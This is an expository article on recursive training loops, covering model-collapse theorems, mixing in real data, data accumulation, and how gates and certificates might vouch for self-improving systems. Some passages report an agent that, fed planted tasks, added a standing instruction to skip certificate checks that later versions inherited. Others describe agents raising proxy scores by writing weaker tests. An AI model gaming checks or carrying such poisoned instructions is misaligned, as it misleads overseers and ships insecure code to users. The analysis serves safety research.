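# Can recursive training loops be formalised and certified as safe?

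## What a recursive training loop is and what it would mean to certify one

A recursive training loop is a process in which each version of a model learns from, or is changed by, material that earlier versions produced. In the simplest case, a language model generates a large body of text, its developers train it further on that text, and the new version generates the text for the next round. A coding agent (a language model with tools for editing and running programs) that rewrites its own standing instructions after each batch of work is also in such a loop, even though its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never change. Certifying a loop as safe would mean giving evidence that a stated property continues to hold round after round, in a form that someone who does not trust the developer can check. Theorems about such loops exist in fields that have had little to do with one another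 (the statistics of synthetic data, computability theory and sequential testing). They concern such different properties that a proof of one can leave the others without any guarantee.

The question has become practical because AI companies now hand a growing share of their own research to their models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its agents' estimated success rate in October 2026 at 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Both companies' figures are self-reported, and both companies say that humans remain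 in the loop. Anthropic also concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI work carries a risk, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. METR, an outside nonprofit evaluator, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October as a year earlier (the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times), with roughly 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Readers cannot verify much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On 10 November, Anthropic then stated in an amended prospectus, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), that it had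 met its own threshold for a doubled pace of progress, based on what it expects from future models. All these figures cover work that people used to do between one model and the next, which is also where a human would check an update, but they do not measure training loops in the strict sense.

### One round, step by step

Write $p_t$ for the model after round $t$. A loop is a sequence $p_0, p_1, p_2, \dots$ in which an update operator $\Phi$ turns each model into the next,

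$$p_{t+1} = \Phi(p_t, \xi_t),$$

where $\xi_t$ stands for everything random in the round, such as which samples happened to come out and in what order training used them. If no new information enters from outside after the start, the loop is closed. A full round has four steps, though many of the loops that researchers study leave out the second and the fourth.

1. Generate. The current model produces texts, images, solved exercises, or proposals for changing its own code.
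2. Select. A filter discards some of the samples, for instance the solutions that fail a test.
3. Train. The remaining samples, perhaps with older or human-made data added, go into training, and a candidate comes out.
4. Decide. A gate compares the candidate with the incumbent, the version now in use, and installs one of the two.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) studies the simplest version of the loop. In each round, the previous model generates $n$ texts independently of one another, then trains on them with a fixed procedure and a fixed budget of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to produce the next model. As a control, the experiment also trains a second lineage from the same starting model, with the same budget, on a fresh slice of real text in every round. Any further training changes a model, so comparing round 5 with round 0 would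 not separate the effects of synthetic data from changes that real data would also have caused.

For systems that change more than their weights, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, use a wider state $S_t$, which contains the computing environment, the model's parameters, and the memory, skills, tools and workflows built around the model. In slightly simplified notation, one round is then

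$$C_t = U_t(S_t, X_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = \mathrm{Commit}\big(S_t, \mathrm{Select}(C_t)\big).$$

An updater $U_t$ draws a random set of candidate changes $C_t$, given the present state and the experience $X_t$. A selection step picks one of them, and committing that change to the present state gives the next state. The formula does not imply that the change improves anything.

The subscript on $U_t$ means that the updater may change too, which is a serious difficulty. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of change, using the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent can add an instruction to its own prompt to run tests first, which changes how it works. It can instead change the rule by which it picks past work to train on, which changes how later versions learn. Or it can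 change the procedure that revises such rules, say from a simple adjustment based on failure counts to a search over several candidate rules. In that last case the update operator in round 10 is not the one used in round 1, so a theorem about a fixed $\Phi$ does not apply to the loop. One can always restore a fixed operator on paper by counting the updater as part of the state, but the theorem's assumptions about $\Phi$ then become much harder to believe, because they have to hold for every updater the system might write.

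### The main types of loop

Most of the literature can be sorted by what data enters the training step. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) names three regimes: Replace, Accumulate and Accumulate-Subsample. The table adds the case where developers mix in real data every round. In the table, the loop starts from $n$ real items and each round generates $n$ synthetic ones.

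| Loop | Training data in round $t$ | Real share of that data |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | only the newest synthetic batch | 0 |
| Accumulate | the original data and every batch since | $1/(t+1)$ |
| Accumulate and subsample | a fixed-size random draw from the accumulated pool | about $1/(t+1)$ |
| Mix | the newest synthetic batch plus a fixed portion of real data | constant |

The two accumulating loops look alike in the last column but train on different amounts of real data. After nine rounds, real data make up a tenth of the training set in both, but the first loop still trains on all $n$ real items, while the subsampling loop trains on only about $n/10$ of them. Names vary between papers. The Replace loop is called the "pure synthetic loop" in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) and the "fully synthetic" loop in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*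 (2026). Some loops involve several models. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) gives each model $i$ a weight $w_{ij}$ on the output of model $j$, and the ordinary single-model loop is the special case $w_{ii}=1$.

Developers can add a filter or a gate to any of these. A filter rejects samples before training, which changes where the loop is heading, for better or worse. A gate decides whether a finished candidate replaces the current system, so it can only block changes. If the current system is acceptable and the gate never errs, the worst outcome is that progress stops.

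### Four properties that go by the name of safety

Statisticians who study these loops mostly ask whether the output distribution collapses, with the model losing diversity and accuracy over the rounds. One of their tools is the fixed point, a model that the update operator leaves unchanged. A loop that approaches a fixed point is stable, but a stable loop can still have collapsed. For example, a model that generates the same sentence every time is a fixed point, because training on its own samples teaches it nothing else. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* reviews an earlier result in which outputs lose variance and settle at trivial fixed points of this sort unless the developer schedules the synthetic data carefully.

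A second tool measures how far the present output has moved from the original. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from a distribution $P$ to a distribution $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

in words, the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of how much likelier $P$ makes the outcome than $Q$ does. It is zero when the two agree. If $P$ is a fair coin and $Q$ a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, it comes to $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$ (the unit is the nat). If $Q$ rules out something that $P$ allows, it is infinite, which is why it suits the study of models that forget rare cases. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* cites a 2025 proof that keeping any fixed fraction of real data in each round holds this divergence from the true distribution below a bound, while the divergence grows without limit as the fraction goes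 to zero.

Work on self-improving agents usually has a different aim, which is to keep a declared score from falling from one version to the next. The true score measures what people want the system to achieve, and the proxy score is the measurable stand-in that the gate or filter computes. A guarantee that "performance never decreases" is nearly always about the proxy. For a coding agent, the true score might be the correctness of its software and the proxy the share of tests passed, which the agent can raise by writing weaker tests. Pu and colleagues cite an actual case in which acceptance scores rose while externally measured correctness declined. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) also gives a formal result in which the gap between proxy and objective makes the true score fall, even though the system never modifies its goals.

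Most people outside these fields would instead take safety to mean that the system keeps its safety behaviour, such as refusing to help with a poisoning or protecting private data. Gong and colleagues insist on separating this from the statistical question, because a distribution can collapse without violating any safety constraint, and a model can become more capable while refusing harmful requests less reliably.

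On the strictest reading, a safe loop never adopts a dangerous update. A guarantee about the average round is not enough, because a single bad change can persist. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on an agent that could edit both a task-performing agent and its own improvement procedure. The experimenters planted benchmark tasks that used self-signed certificates, with which a website vouches for its own identity. The agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and produced insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

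A small calculation shows how far apart these properties can lie. Take an assistant that receives one harmful request in every thousand and refuses 99% of them. In each round it answers a fresh set of requests, and a selection rule that favours helpful-looking answers swaps half of the refusals of harmful requests for compliant answers. Its developers then train the next version on a mix of 90% of this material and 10% of the original data, where the refusal rate is still 99%. Suppose that training reproduces the mix exactly and that nothing changes for the other 999 requests. The refusal rate $r_t$ obeys

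$$r_{t+1} = 0.9\cdot\tfrac12\, r_t + 0.1\cdot 0.99 = 0.45\,r_t + 0.099.$$

The share of harmful requests that the assistant refuses falls from 99% to 54%, 34% and 25% in successive rounds, and approaches a fixed point at 18%, since $0.45\cdot 0.18 + 0.099 = 0.18$. At that point the assistant complies with 82% of harmful requests, up from 1%. The divergence between the original output and the output at the fixed point is only about 0.0016 nats, some three hundred times smaller than for the two coins. The loop does very well by the statistical standard, because real data enter in every round, the distribution barely changes, and the helpfulness score used for selection has gone up.

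The divergence barely reflects the change because it weights each request by how often it comes up, and harmful requests are rare. Computed on the harmful requests alone, it is 1.64 nats, which is large enough to reveal the failure. A model can also collapse without losing its refusals. If it answers every request with the same refusal, it has collapsed completely but still refuses harmful requests.

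### What a guarantee has to state

From here on, a guarantee means a theorem that a property holds, or holds with a stated probability, whenever certain assumptions hold. To know what a guarantee covers, readers need the model of the system (weights only, or also prompts, memory and tools; a fixed update operator or a changing one) and the specification, which is the exact statement of the property. "Refuses harmful requests" is too vague to be a specification, but "refuses at least 99% of requests drawn from this collection, as judged by this evaluator" is exact enough that readers can look for its weaknesses by asking what the collection leaves out and how often the evaluator errs.

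The assumptions deserve as much attention as the conclusion, because even innocent-looking ones can fail. Theories of recursive training assume that each round's synthetic samples are fresh random draws from the current model. *Break Step* (2026) studies pipelines that restart the random-number generator from the same seed in every round, which is easy to do by accident and makes the sampler replay its draws. Seven of the eight model checkpoints tested lost diversity fast under the replay. With independent seeds, all seven kept their diversity, and five of the eight showed the slow drift expected from theory. The theorems were still correct, but they did not apply to the replayed loops, which violated the assumption of fresh draws.

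A guarantee also has to specify the number of rounds it covers and the probability of error over those rounds. Suppose a gate has a 5% chance of passing a bad candidate and tests one bad candidate per round, with independent tests. Over twenty rounds, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A per-round error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the risk in a long loop, and some statistical gates use a risk budget, which is a total probability of wrong acceptance divided among the rounds.

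A certificate is narrower than a guarantee. It is checkable evidence, either a proof or a valid statistical test, that one particular model or update meets a specification. Suppose a candidate refuses all of 300 harmful requests. On its own, this is only a test result, since the requests might have been easy or the candidate might have trained on them. It becomes a certificate if the evaluators drew the requests at random from a stated collection after the candidate was final, fixed the pass mark beforehand, and can rely on the judge that scores the responses. A model that fails on 1% or more of that collection would get through 300 draws without a failure with probability at most $0.99^{300}$, about 4.9%, so the refusals certify at 95% confidence that the candidate's failure rate on the collection is below 1%. The guarantee is the theorem behind this calculation, which holds for any candidate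 tested in this way. The certificate does not cover requests from outside the collection or the candidate's successor.

In terms borrowed from logic, a gate is sound if it never accepts a bad update and complete if it never rejects a good one. Suppose there are ten candidates, six good and four bad. A gate that accepts only three of the good ones is sound but not complete, while a gate that accepts all six good ones and one bad one is complete but not sound. A gate can be made sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. However, *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no program that always reaches a verdict can be both sound and complete when candidates can depend on the gate that judges them, even if the gate targets the true score itself. Statistical gates relax the soundness requirement, and their specification includes a maximum probability of accepting a bad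 update.

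## When training on a model's own output degrades it, and when real data prevent this

A closed loop loses part of its starting distribution even when every step works as intended, because each round passes on only a finite sample. Suppose that a model writes a certain kind of sentence with probability 0.01, and that the next model trains on 100 samples of its text. The chance that none of them contains this kind of sentence is $0.99^{100}$, about 37%. If training sets each probability to the observed frequency, the new model then gives this kind probability zero and never writes it, so later models can't relearn it. If the kind survives the first round, it runs a similar risk in the next, and the overall chance of losing it within two rounds is 53%.

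Larger samples shift the problem to rarer kinds of sentence. With 10,000 samples per round, a kind of sentence with probability 0.01 is almost certain to appear in any one round, but a kind with probability 0.0001 has the same 37% chance of being missed. Neural networks usually leave a little probability for things absent from their training data, so in practice the loss is less final than in this calculation.

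### How fast a closed loop narrows

Setting probabilities to observed frequencies is the simplest case of maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. For this case one can compute the average loss of diversity exactly. Let $D_t$ be the probability that two independent outputs of the model in round $t$ differ in kind. The next model copies the frequencies in $n$ samples, so drawing two outputs from it amounts to picking two of those samples at random, with replacement. With probability $1/n$ both picks land on the same sample and cannot differ. Otherwise they are two independent outputs of the old model. On average, therefore,

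$$\mathbb{E}[D_{t+1}] = \Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\,D_t .$$

The same argument applies to a Gaussian, the bell curve described by its mean and variance, because the variance is half the average squared difference between two draws. A Gaussian refitted by maximum likelihood to 100 of its own samples keeps 99% of its variance per round on average, so half is gone after 69 rounds. The mean also drifts, because each refit sets it to the average of a random sample. The curve eventually narrows to a spike, typically about one original standard deviation from where it started.

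Maximum likelihood slightly underestimates variances, and statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* that even with this correction, the expected standard deviation shrinks by a constant factor each round. In one dimension with $n=100$, the factor is about 0.9975. The average variance over many runs stays constant, but only because the distribution grows very wide in a few runs while it narrows in the typical run.

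Sampling loss is slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) estimates that a Gaussian's standard deviation takes roughly $n$ rounds to reach zero, where $n$ is the number of samples per round, and finds that the time until a word disappears is about proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus. A Gaussian loop with a million samples per round would need on the order of a million rounds, far more than anyone will run, but rare words disappear much sooner. If a real loop degrades broadly within five or ten rounds, sampling loss is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and it makes sense to also check how the developers sample from the model and how well each version fits its data.

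The phenomenon became widely known through Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, who concluded in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024) that indiscriminate training on model-generated content causes irreversible defects in the resulting models. According to Wang, Niu and Li in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), however, the proof covers discrete and Gaussian models that train on synthetic data alone. Wang and colleagues add that related work from 2023 put a small part of the original data back in each round, which slowed the degradation but did not stop it. The main question in later theoretical work was whether real data prevent collapse or merely delay it.

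*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) extends the negative result beyond particular families of distributions. It considers a loop without outside data, in which each model is flexible enough to overfit a finite sample of its predecessor's output. The paper's theorem is that the expected entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are, falls in each round until the loop reaches a degenerate fixed point, with all probability on one output or a few. The finite sample causes this decline, since a model that copied its predecessor's distribution exactly would leave the entropy unchanged.

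A second argument in the paper does not depend on sample size. By the data processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about where the data came from, so later models in a closed loop can never contain more information about the original distribution than the first model did. The paper concludes that "intelligence" cannot grow in such a loop. That is a stronger claim than the inequality supports, since a system can get better at a task by working out the consequences of information it already has, as a chess program does with the rules of chess. The paper itself exempts systems with fixed rules or an external verifier, such as a game engine, from its collapse theorems.

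Experiments on full-sized language models are consistent with the modest version of the claim. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026) trained the OLMo-2 models further on text they had generated, over several rounds. This naive self-training did not improve text prediction or task performance at any model size. The paper attributes the self-improvement that other researchers report to outside knowledge that human designers added to the training pipelines through prompts and filters.

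### Real data as a restoring force

Why real data help is easiest to see for a single number. Let $\mu_t$ be the mean of the model's outputs in round $t$, $\mu$ the mean of the real data, and $s$ the share of fresh real data in every round's training set. Then

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-s)\,\mu_t + s\,\mu + \xi_t ,$$

where $\xi_t$ is sampling noise with some variance $v$. Without real data ($s=0$), nothing corrects earlier errors, and the expected squared error after $t$ rounds is $tv$. With real data, each round removes a fraction $s$ of the accumulated error, and the expected squared error levels off at $v/(1-(1-s)^2)$. This is about $5.3v$ when 10% of the data are real and about $50v$ when 1% are. Real data therefore do not remove the error, but they keep it from growing.

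*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors* uses this recursion to argue that a loop collapses if the outside share goes to zero, as it would in a system that gradually came to rely on its own output. This is right if the noise stays constant in size, because the outside data's pull toward the real distribution weakens while the noise does not. Without noise, the share can go to zero without causing collapse if it shrinks slowly enough. A model with unlimited capacity and unlimited samples reproduces the training mixture exactly, so each round multiplies its deviation from the real distribution by $1-s_t$, where $s_t$ is the outside share in round $t$. The deviation vanishes if the shares add up to infinity. With $s_t = 1/(t+1)$, only $1/(t+1)$ of the original deviation remains after $t$ rounds. With $s_t = 1/(t+1)^2$, the deviation never falls below half its original size.

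Bertrand and colleagues proved a stability theorem for models with limited capacity. In their loop, developers keep a fixed set of real data and add $\lambda$ synthetic samples per real sample in each round, so real data make up $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the training set. The theorem idealises both parts as unlimited samples. Starting from the present parameters $\theta_t$, training moves to the nearest local maximum of

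$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log p_{\theta'}(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\theta_t}}\big[\log p_{\theta'}(x)\big]$$

over the new parameters $\theta'$. The left-hand term rewards a good fit to real data, and the right-hand term a good fit to the current model's output. The theorem uses four further quantities.

- $\theta^\star$ is the best fit to the real data alone, the point to which the loop should return.
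- $\varepsilon$ measures how far even this best fit is from the data. It is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one into the other.
- $\alpha$ is the smallest curvature of the real-data term at $\theta^\star$. If $\alpha$ is large, the fit worsens sharply when the parameters move away from $\theta^\star$ in any direction.
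- $L$ limits how much the curvature of $\log p_\theta(x)$, taken with respect to the parameters, can change from one data point $x$ to another.

The assumptions are that such an $L$ exists for all parameters near $\theta^\star$, that the real-data term is twice continuously differentiable there, and that $\alpha$ is positive. The proof also needs $\varepsilon L < \alpha$, so that the training objective has only one maximum in the neighbourhood. Under these assumptions, if

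$$\lambda\Big(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big) < \frac12 ,$$

then there is some distance $\delta$ such that every loop that starts within $\delta$ of $\theta^\star$ converges to $\theta^\star$.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose that the current parameters are off by a small vector $u$. The real data pull the next model towards $\theta^\star$ with a strength given by their curvature matrix $A$. The synthetic data pull it towards the current, displaced parameters with strength $\lambda B$, where $B$ is the corresponding matrix for data from the model. The new displacement $u'$ balances the two:

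$$A\,u' + \lambda B\,(u'-u) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u' = (A+\lambda B)^{-1}\lambda B\,u .$$

If the best fit matched the data perfectly, $A$ and $B$ would be equal. Since it misses by $\varepsilon$, they can differ by up to $L\varepsilon$, and relative to $A$ the synthetic pull can be up to $1+L\varepsilon/\alpha$ times as strong as in the perfect case. Writing $\kappa = \lambda(1+L\varepsilon/\alpha)$, one obtains

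$$\|u'\| \le \frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}\,\|u\| .$$

The factor is below 1 exactly when $\kappa$ is below $1/2$. The update is then a contraction near $\theta^\star$, meaning that every round shrinks the displacement by at least a fixed proportion. (The conclusion of the paper prints the condition with 1 in place of $1/2$, which would not make the factor smaller than 1.)

If $L\varepsilon/\alpha = 0.5$, the condition becomes $1.5\lambda < 0.5$, so $\lambda$ must be below one third, and more than three quarters of the training data must be real. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the factor is $0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$, and five rounds reduce the initial displacement to under 2% of its size. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the factor is 0.82, and 37% of the displacement can remain after five rounds. Even with a perfect model class ($\varepsilon = 0$), the condition requires $\lambda < 1/2$.

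The condition can be stricter than necessary. For a model with one parameter, the exact factor is $\lambda b/(a+\lambda b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two curvatures, and it is below 1 for every finite $\lambda$. The general bound has a minus sign in the denominator because the proof covers the worst case with many parameters. Bertrand and colleagues present the condition as sufficient and leave open whether anything like it is necessary. They show only that some real data must remain, since the Gaussian loop collapses without any.

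The restriction to a neighbourhood of $\theta^\star$ is more serious, because the theorem does not give a value for $\delta$, so nobody can check whether a particular trained network starts close enough. Large neural networks also tend to have directions in which the parameters can move without affecting the output. The curvature in those directions is zero, which violates the assumption on $\alpha$.

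With finite samples, the loop stays near $\theta^\star$ instead of converging to it. If each actual update lands within a distance $e$ of the ideal one, a contraction with factor $\rho$ eventually keeps the total error below roughly $e/(1-\rho)$. This bound is $1.75e$ for the example with $\lambda=0.2$ and $5.5e$ for $\lambda=0.3$. In the theorem, $e$ falls with the size of the dataset and grows very slowly with the number of rounds. The theorem assumes that finite training comes this close to the ideal parameters, which Bertrand and colleagues concede is a relatively strong assumption.

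They also tested the prediction on image generators, including EDM, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images step by step. In each round, they fine-tuned the network on all the real images plus a varying number of generated ones. Training on generated images alone diverged on every dataset. With real images included, EDM remained stable on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, at every ratio up to one generated image per real image. On a dataset of faces, it was stable only at ratios below $1/2$. This matches the theoretical limit, but probably by coincidence, since nobody measured $L$, $\varepsilon$ or $\alpha$ for these networks.

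### Why accumulating data bounds the error

Developers need not hold the real share constant, because the error can remain bounded even as that share falls towards zero in the Accumulate loop. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that replacing the data in each round led towards collapse, while accumulating them avoided it, across a range of model sizes, architectures and settings. The paper explains the difference with linear regression, in which a model predicts an output as a weighted sum of inputs.

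Suppose that the loop reuses the same inputs in each round. The current model labels them, random noise of constant size comes on top, and the next model fits the labels by least squares. Let $w_t$ be the weights after round $t$, $e_t$ the error that the noise in round $t$ would cause in a fit to that batch alone, and $V$ the expected squared size of this error. In the Replace loop, each model fits only the newest batch, so

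$$w_t = w_{t-1} + e_t ,$$

and the expected squared error after $t$ rounds is $tV$. In the Accumulate loop, $w_t$ is the average of the fits to all $t$ batches. The older batches on their own would give $w_{t-1}$ again, and the new batch, which has a weight of $1/t$, would give $w_{t-1}+e_t$. Hence

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \frac{e_t}{t}, \qquad \text{expected squared error} = V\Big(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{t^2}\Big) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,V \approx 1.645\,V .$$

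After 100 rounds the error is $100V$ with replacement and $1.635V$ with accumulation. With accumulation, each round still adds the same amount of new noise, but the pool of data keeps growing, so the effect of that noise shrinks fast enough to keep the total error finite. The error never falls below $V$, the error of the first model, because no round adds information about the true weights. Accumulation also requires more computation, since round 100 has to train on a hundred batches.

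Linear regression is an unusually well-behaved case. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) studies accumulation for maximum likelihood more generally. Under standard regularity assumptions, the loop avoids collapse even as the real share vanishes, provided that the number of samples per round grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. This requirement is mild, since the logarithm only doubles when the number of rounds rises from a thousand to a million. Without the regularity assumptions, however, the paper constructs models for which maximum likelihood would find the truth given enough real data, but the accumulating loop collapses arbitrarily quickly. These models are artificial, but they show that a method that learns well from real data can still be unstable in an accumulating loop.

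### How little outside information is enough

If new real data keep arriving, the loop can do better than keep its error bounded. Wang and colleagues analyse a loop that resembles training on the open web, where fresh human material and fresh model output arrive together, nobody can tell them apart, and everything remains in the pool. Let $s$ be the real share of each new batch. The theorem assumes that the learning method, given $n$ real samples, comes within a constant times $n^{-\beta}$ of the true distribution, uniformly over a convex class of distributions. It also assumes a convex measure of distance, which most of the usual ones are. Then the distance between the model in round $t$ and the true distribution shrinks at least as fast as

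$$t^{-\min(\beta,\,s)} ,$$

apart from a logarithmic factor when $\beta = s$.

The exponent $s$ arises because a share $1-s$ of the pool comes from earlier models, so the pool is about $1-s$ times as far from the truth as those models were on average. Errors that fall as $t^{-s}$ satisfy this relation. The learning method adds its own error, which falls as $t^{-\beta}$, and the slower of the two rates dominates. If $\beta = 1/2$, a real share of 60% gives the same rate as purely real data, and halving the error bound takes four times as many rounds. At a real share of 20% it takes 32 times as many rounds, and at 10% about a thousand times. The loop still converges in theory at these lower shares, but a developer who relies on the bound would wait a very long time.

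Wang and colleagues report that experiments with simulated data, images and text confirm the convergence and the change of regime. The theorem's weak point is probably its assumption about the learner. The assumption concerns independent samples from one distribution, but the learner has to do about as well on a pool of batches from successive models, with each batch depending on the earlier ones. For language models, Wang and colleagues claim the required rate only for certain classes, under constraints on the architecture.

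*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), a statistical physics preprint, shows that adding a single outside data point in every round of training can be enough to prevent collapse, depending on the model and on where the point comes from. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), which announced the paper's publication in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026, makes the broader claim that one point prevents collapse "in all cases".

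The model class is the exponential family, in which the probability of an outcome $x$ is proportional to $\exp\big(\sum_a \theta_a\phi_a(x)\big)$, with parameters $\theta_a$ and fixed functions $\phi_a$. To fit such a model, one needs only the averages of the $\phi_a$ over the data. The collapse argument requires the $\phi_a$ to be bounded, as they are for a coin or a table of categories. Maximum likelihood sets the model's averages equal to the sample's averages, so each average is a martingale, meaning that its expected value in the next round is its present value. These bounded averages keep moving at random until they reach a state with no sampling noise, which for a coin means always heads or always tails. The chance of ending at "always heads" equals the starting probability of heads. A kind of sentence that starts with probability 0.01 therefore has a 1% chance of taking over the model's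 entire output and a 99% chance of disappearing.

Now let each round use $M$ samples from the model and $m$ points from an outside distribution $q$. For large $M$, Jangjoo and colleagues find that the parameters settle into a stable pattern of fluctuation, with long-run density

$$p_{\text{st}}(\theta) \;\propto\; p_0(\theta)^{2u}\; e^{-2m\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,f_\theta)} .$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model's distribution. The prior $p_0$ describes which parameters the fitting method favours before it uses any data, and $u$ is 1 if the method uses the prior and 0 if it is plain maximum likelihood. The formula holds only if the right-hand side has a finite total; otherwise, the loop collapses.

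$M$ does not appear in the formula, so one outside point per round has the same long-run effect among a thousand synthetic samples as among a million. This is surprising because one point in a million makes almost no difference in ordinary statistics. In the loop, however, the pull of a single point and the variance that sampling noise adds per round are both of order $1/M$, so the balance between them does not depend on $M$.

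We can use the formula for a coin to calculate how accurate this makes the model. If the outside source is a fair coin, with one flip per round and no prior, the density, rewritten for the model's probability of heads, is flat, so in the long run the model is as likely to give heads a probability near 0.05 as one near 0.5. The model avoids collapse but does not learn that the coin is fair. In general, if the coin's true probability of heads is $q$ and the loop uses $m$ outside flips per round, the variance of the model's heads probability is $q(1-q)/(2m+1)$. A loop with 50 outside flips per round is therefore about as accurate as a single estimate from 101 real flips, however many synthetic flips it uses.

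The model retains rare outcomes less reliably. If the outside source produces an outcome with probability 0.01 and contributes one point per round, the model's probability for that outcome averages 0.01 over time, but it is below 0.001 nearly 90% of the time and occasionally rises much higher. "No collapse" in this sense would therefore give little assurance that a model keeps a rare but serious behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request.

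Outside data or a prior can also fail outright. If the outside coin always lands heads, the density has no finite total and the model ends at "always heads". For a Poisson distribution, which describes counts, Jangjoo and colleagues show that a particular prior alone does not stop the mean from falling to zero, while outside data do. Where a prior alone prevents collapse, the long-run density is proportional to $p_0(\theta)^2$, which does not depend on the original data. The loop then stays diverse, but around whatever the training method favours. King's College London reports similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and the researchers hope to test the principles on larger networks. In *Lost in Retraining*, a news article for one of the research centres involved, Foffano notes that the models in the theory differ from realistic neural networks.

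### Loops that degrade despite real data

A constant supply of real data does not guarantee stability if the loop amplifies small differences. At ICLR 2025, Fu and colleagues presented what *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes as the first generalisation error bounds for self-consuming loops. These bounds limit how far the trained model can be from the true distribution. They require a non-negligible share of real data and recursive stability. A loop is recursively stable if two runs whose original datasets differ in a single item still produce similar outputs after many rounds. If every round multiplied the difference by 0.9, about half a percent of it would remain after fifty rounds. If every round multiplied it by 1.1, it would grow to more than a hundred times its original size, and one accidental item in the data could determine what the final model does.

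Sampling at a low temperature produces such an amplification. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the generated text is. At temperature 1, developers sample from the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures make the likely outputs even more likely. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that in a loop with low-temperature sampling, for almost every starting point, the probability of every output except one goes to zero. The paper adds that its results also hold when each round includes a limited amount of outside data.

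A small example shows how sharpening can overpower real data. Let a model choose between two equally good answers, A and B, and let 10% of the training data in each round be real and evenly split between them. The other 90% comes from the model at temperature $1/2$, which squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. If $x$ is the probability of A, then

$$x_{t+1} = 0.1\cdot\frac12 + 0.9\cdot\frac{x_t^2}{x_t^2+(1-x_t)^2} .$$

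An even split is an unstable fixed point. Near it, sharpening doubles any imbalance and the real data then reduce the result by only a tenth, so the imbalance grows by a factor of 1.8 per round. Starting from 51%, the share of answer A reaches almost 95% within ten rounds and stays there, even though the real data remain balanced. The stability theorem of Bertrand and colleagues does not apply here because it assumes that the synthetic data are sampled from the model's own distribution, at temperature 1.

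The source of the data also matters when several models learn from one another. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) represents such a system as a network with an arrow from each data source to each model that trains on it. For a wide range of learning scenarios, the paper shows that a model collapses in the long run exactly when a path of arrows leads to it from an unstable source. In one example, a model trains only on another model's output but never collapses, because the other model gets its data from stable sources. The share of synthetic data in a model's training set is therefore not enough to predict collapse. A company that buys synthetic data would also have to know where its supplier's model gets its data, and trace any synthetic data in that supply back in the same way.

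Adding more models without adding information does not help either. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors* considers an ensemble in which each model trains on the average output of all of them. If the share of outside data falls to zero, the ensemble is still a closed loop. It may lose diversity more slowly than a single model, but it cannot recover whatever all its members under-represented at the start.

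### What closeness to the data is worth for safety

The positive theorems certify that a model stays near some reference, either the true distribution or the best fit to the data, or that its error remains below a bound. Applying them to harmful behaviour requires converting the distance into probabilities of particular outputs. This is easy with total variation distance, which the theorem of Wang and colleagues uses, because it is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. If a loop has brought the model within 0.01 of the true distribution, and one in 10,000 texts in that distribution is dangerous, then up to 1.01% of the model's texts could be dangerous, about a hundred times as many. To ensure that the rate at most doubles, the distance would have to fall to 0.0001. Even if the distance shrinks at the favourable rate of $t^{-1/2}$,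 this takes 10,000 times as many rounds. The theorem of Bertrand and colleagues needs another step, because it limits the distance between parameters and gives no rate at which a change in parameters alters what the model writes.

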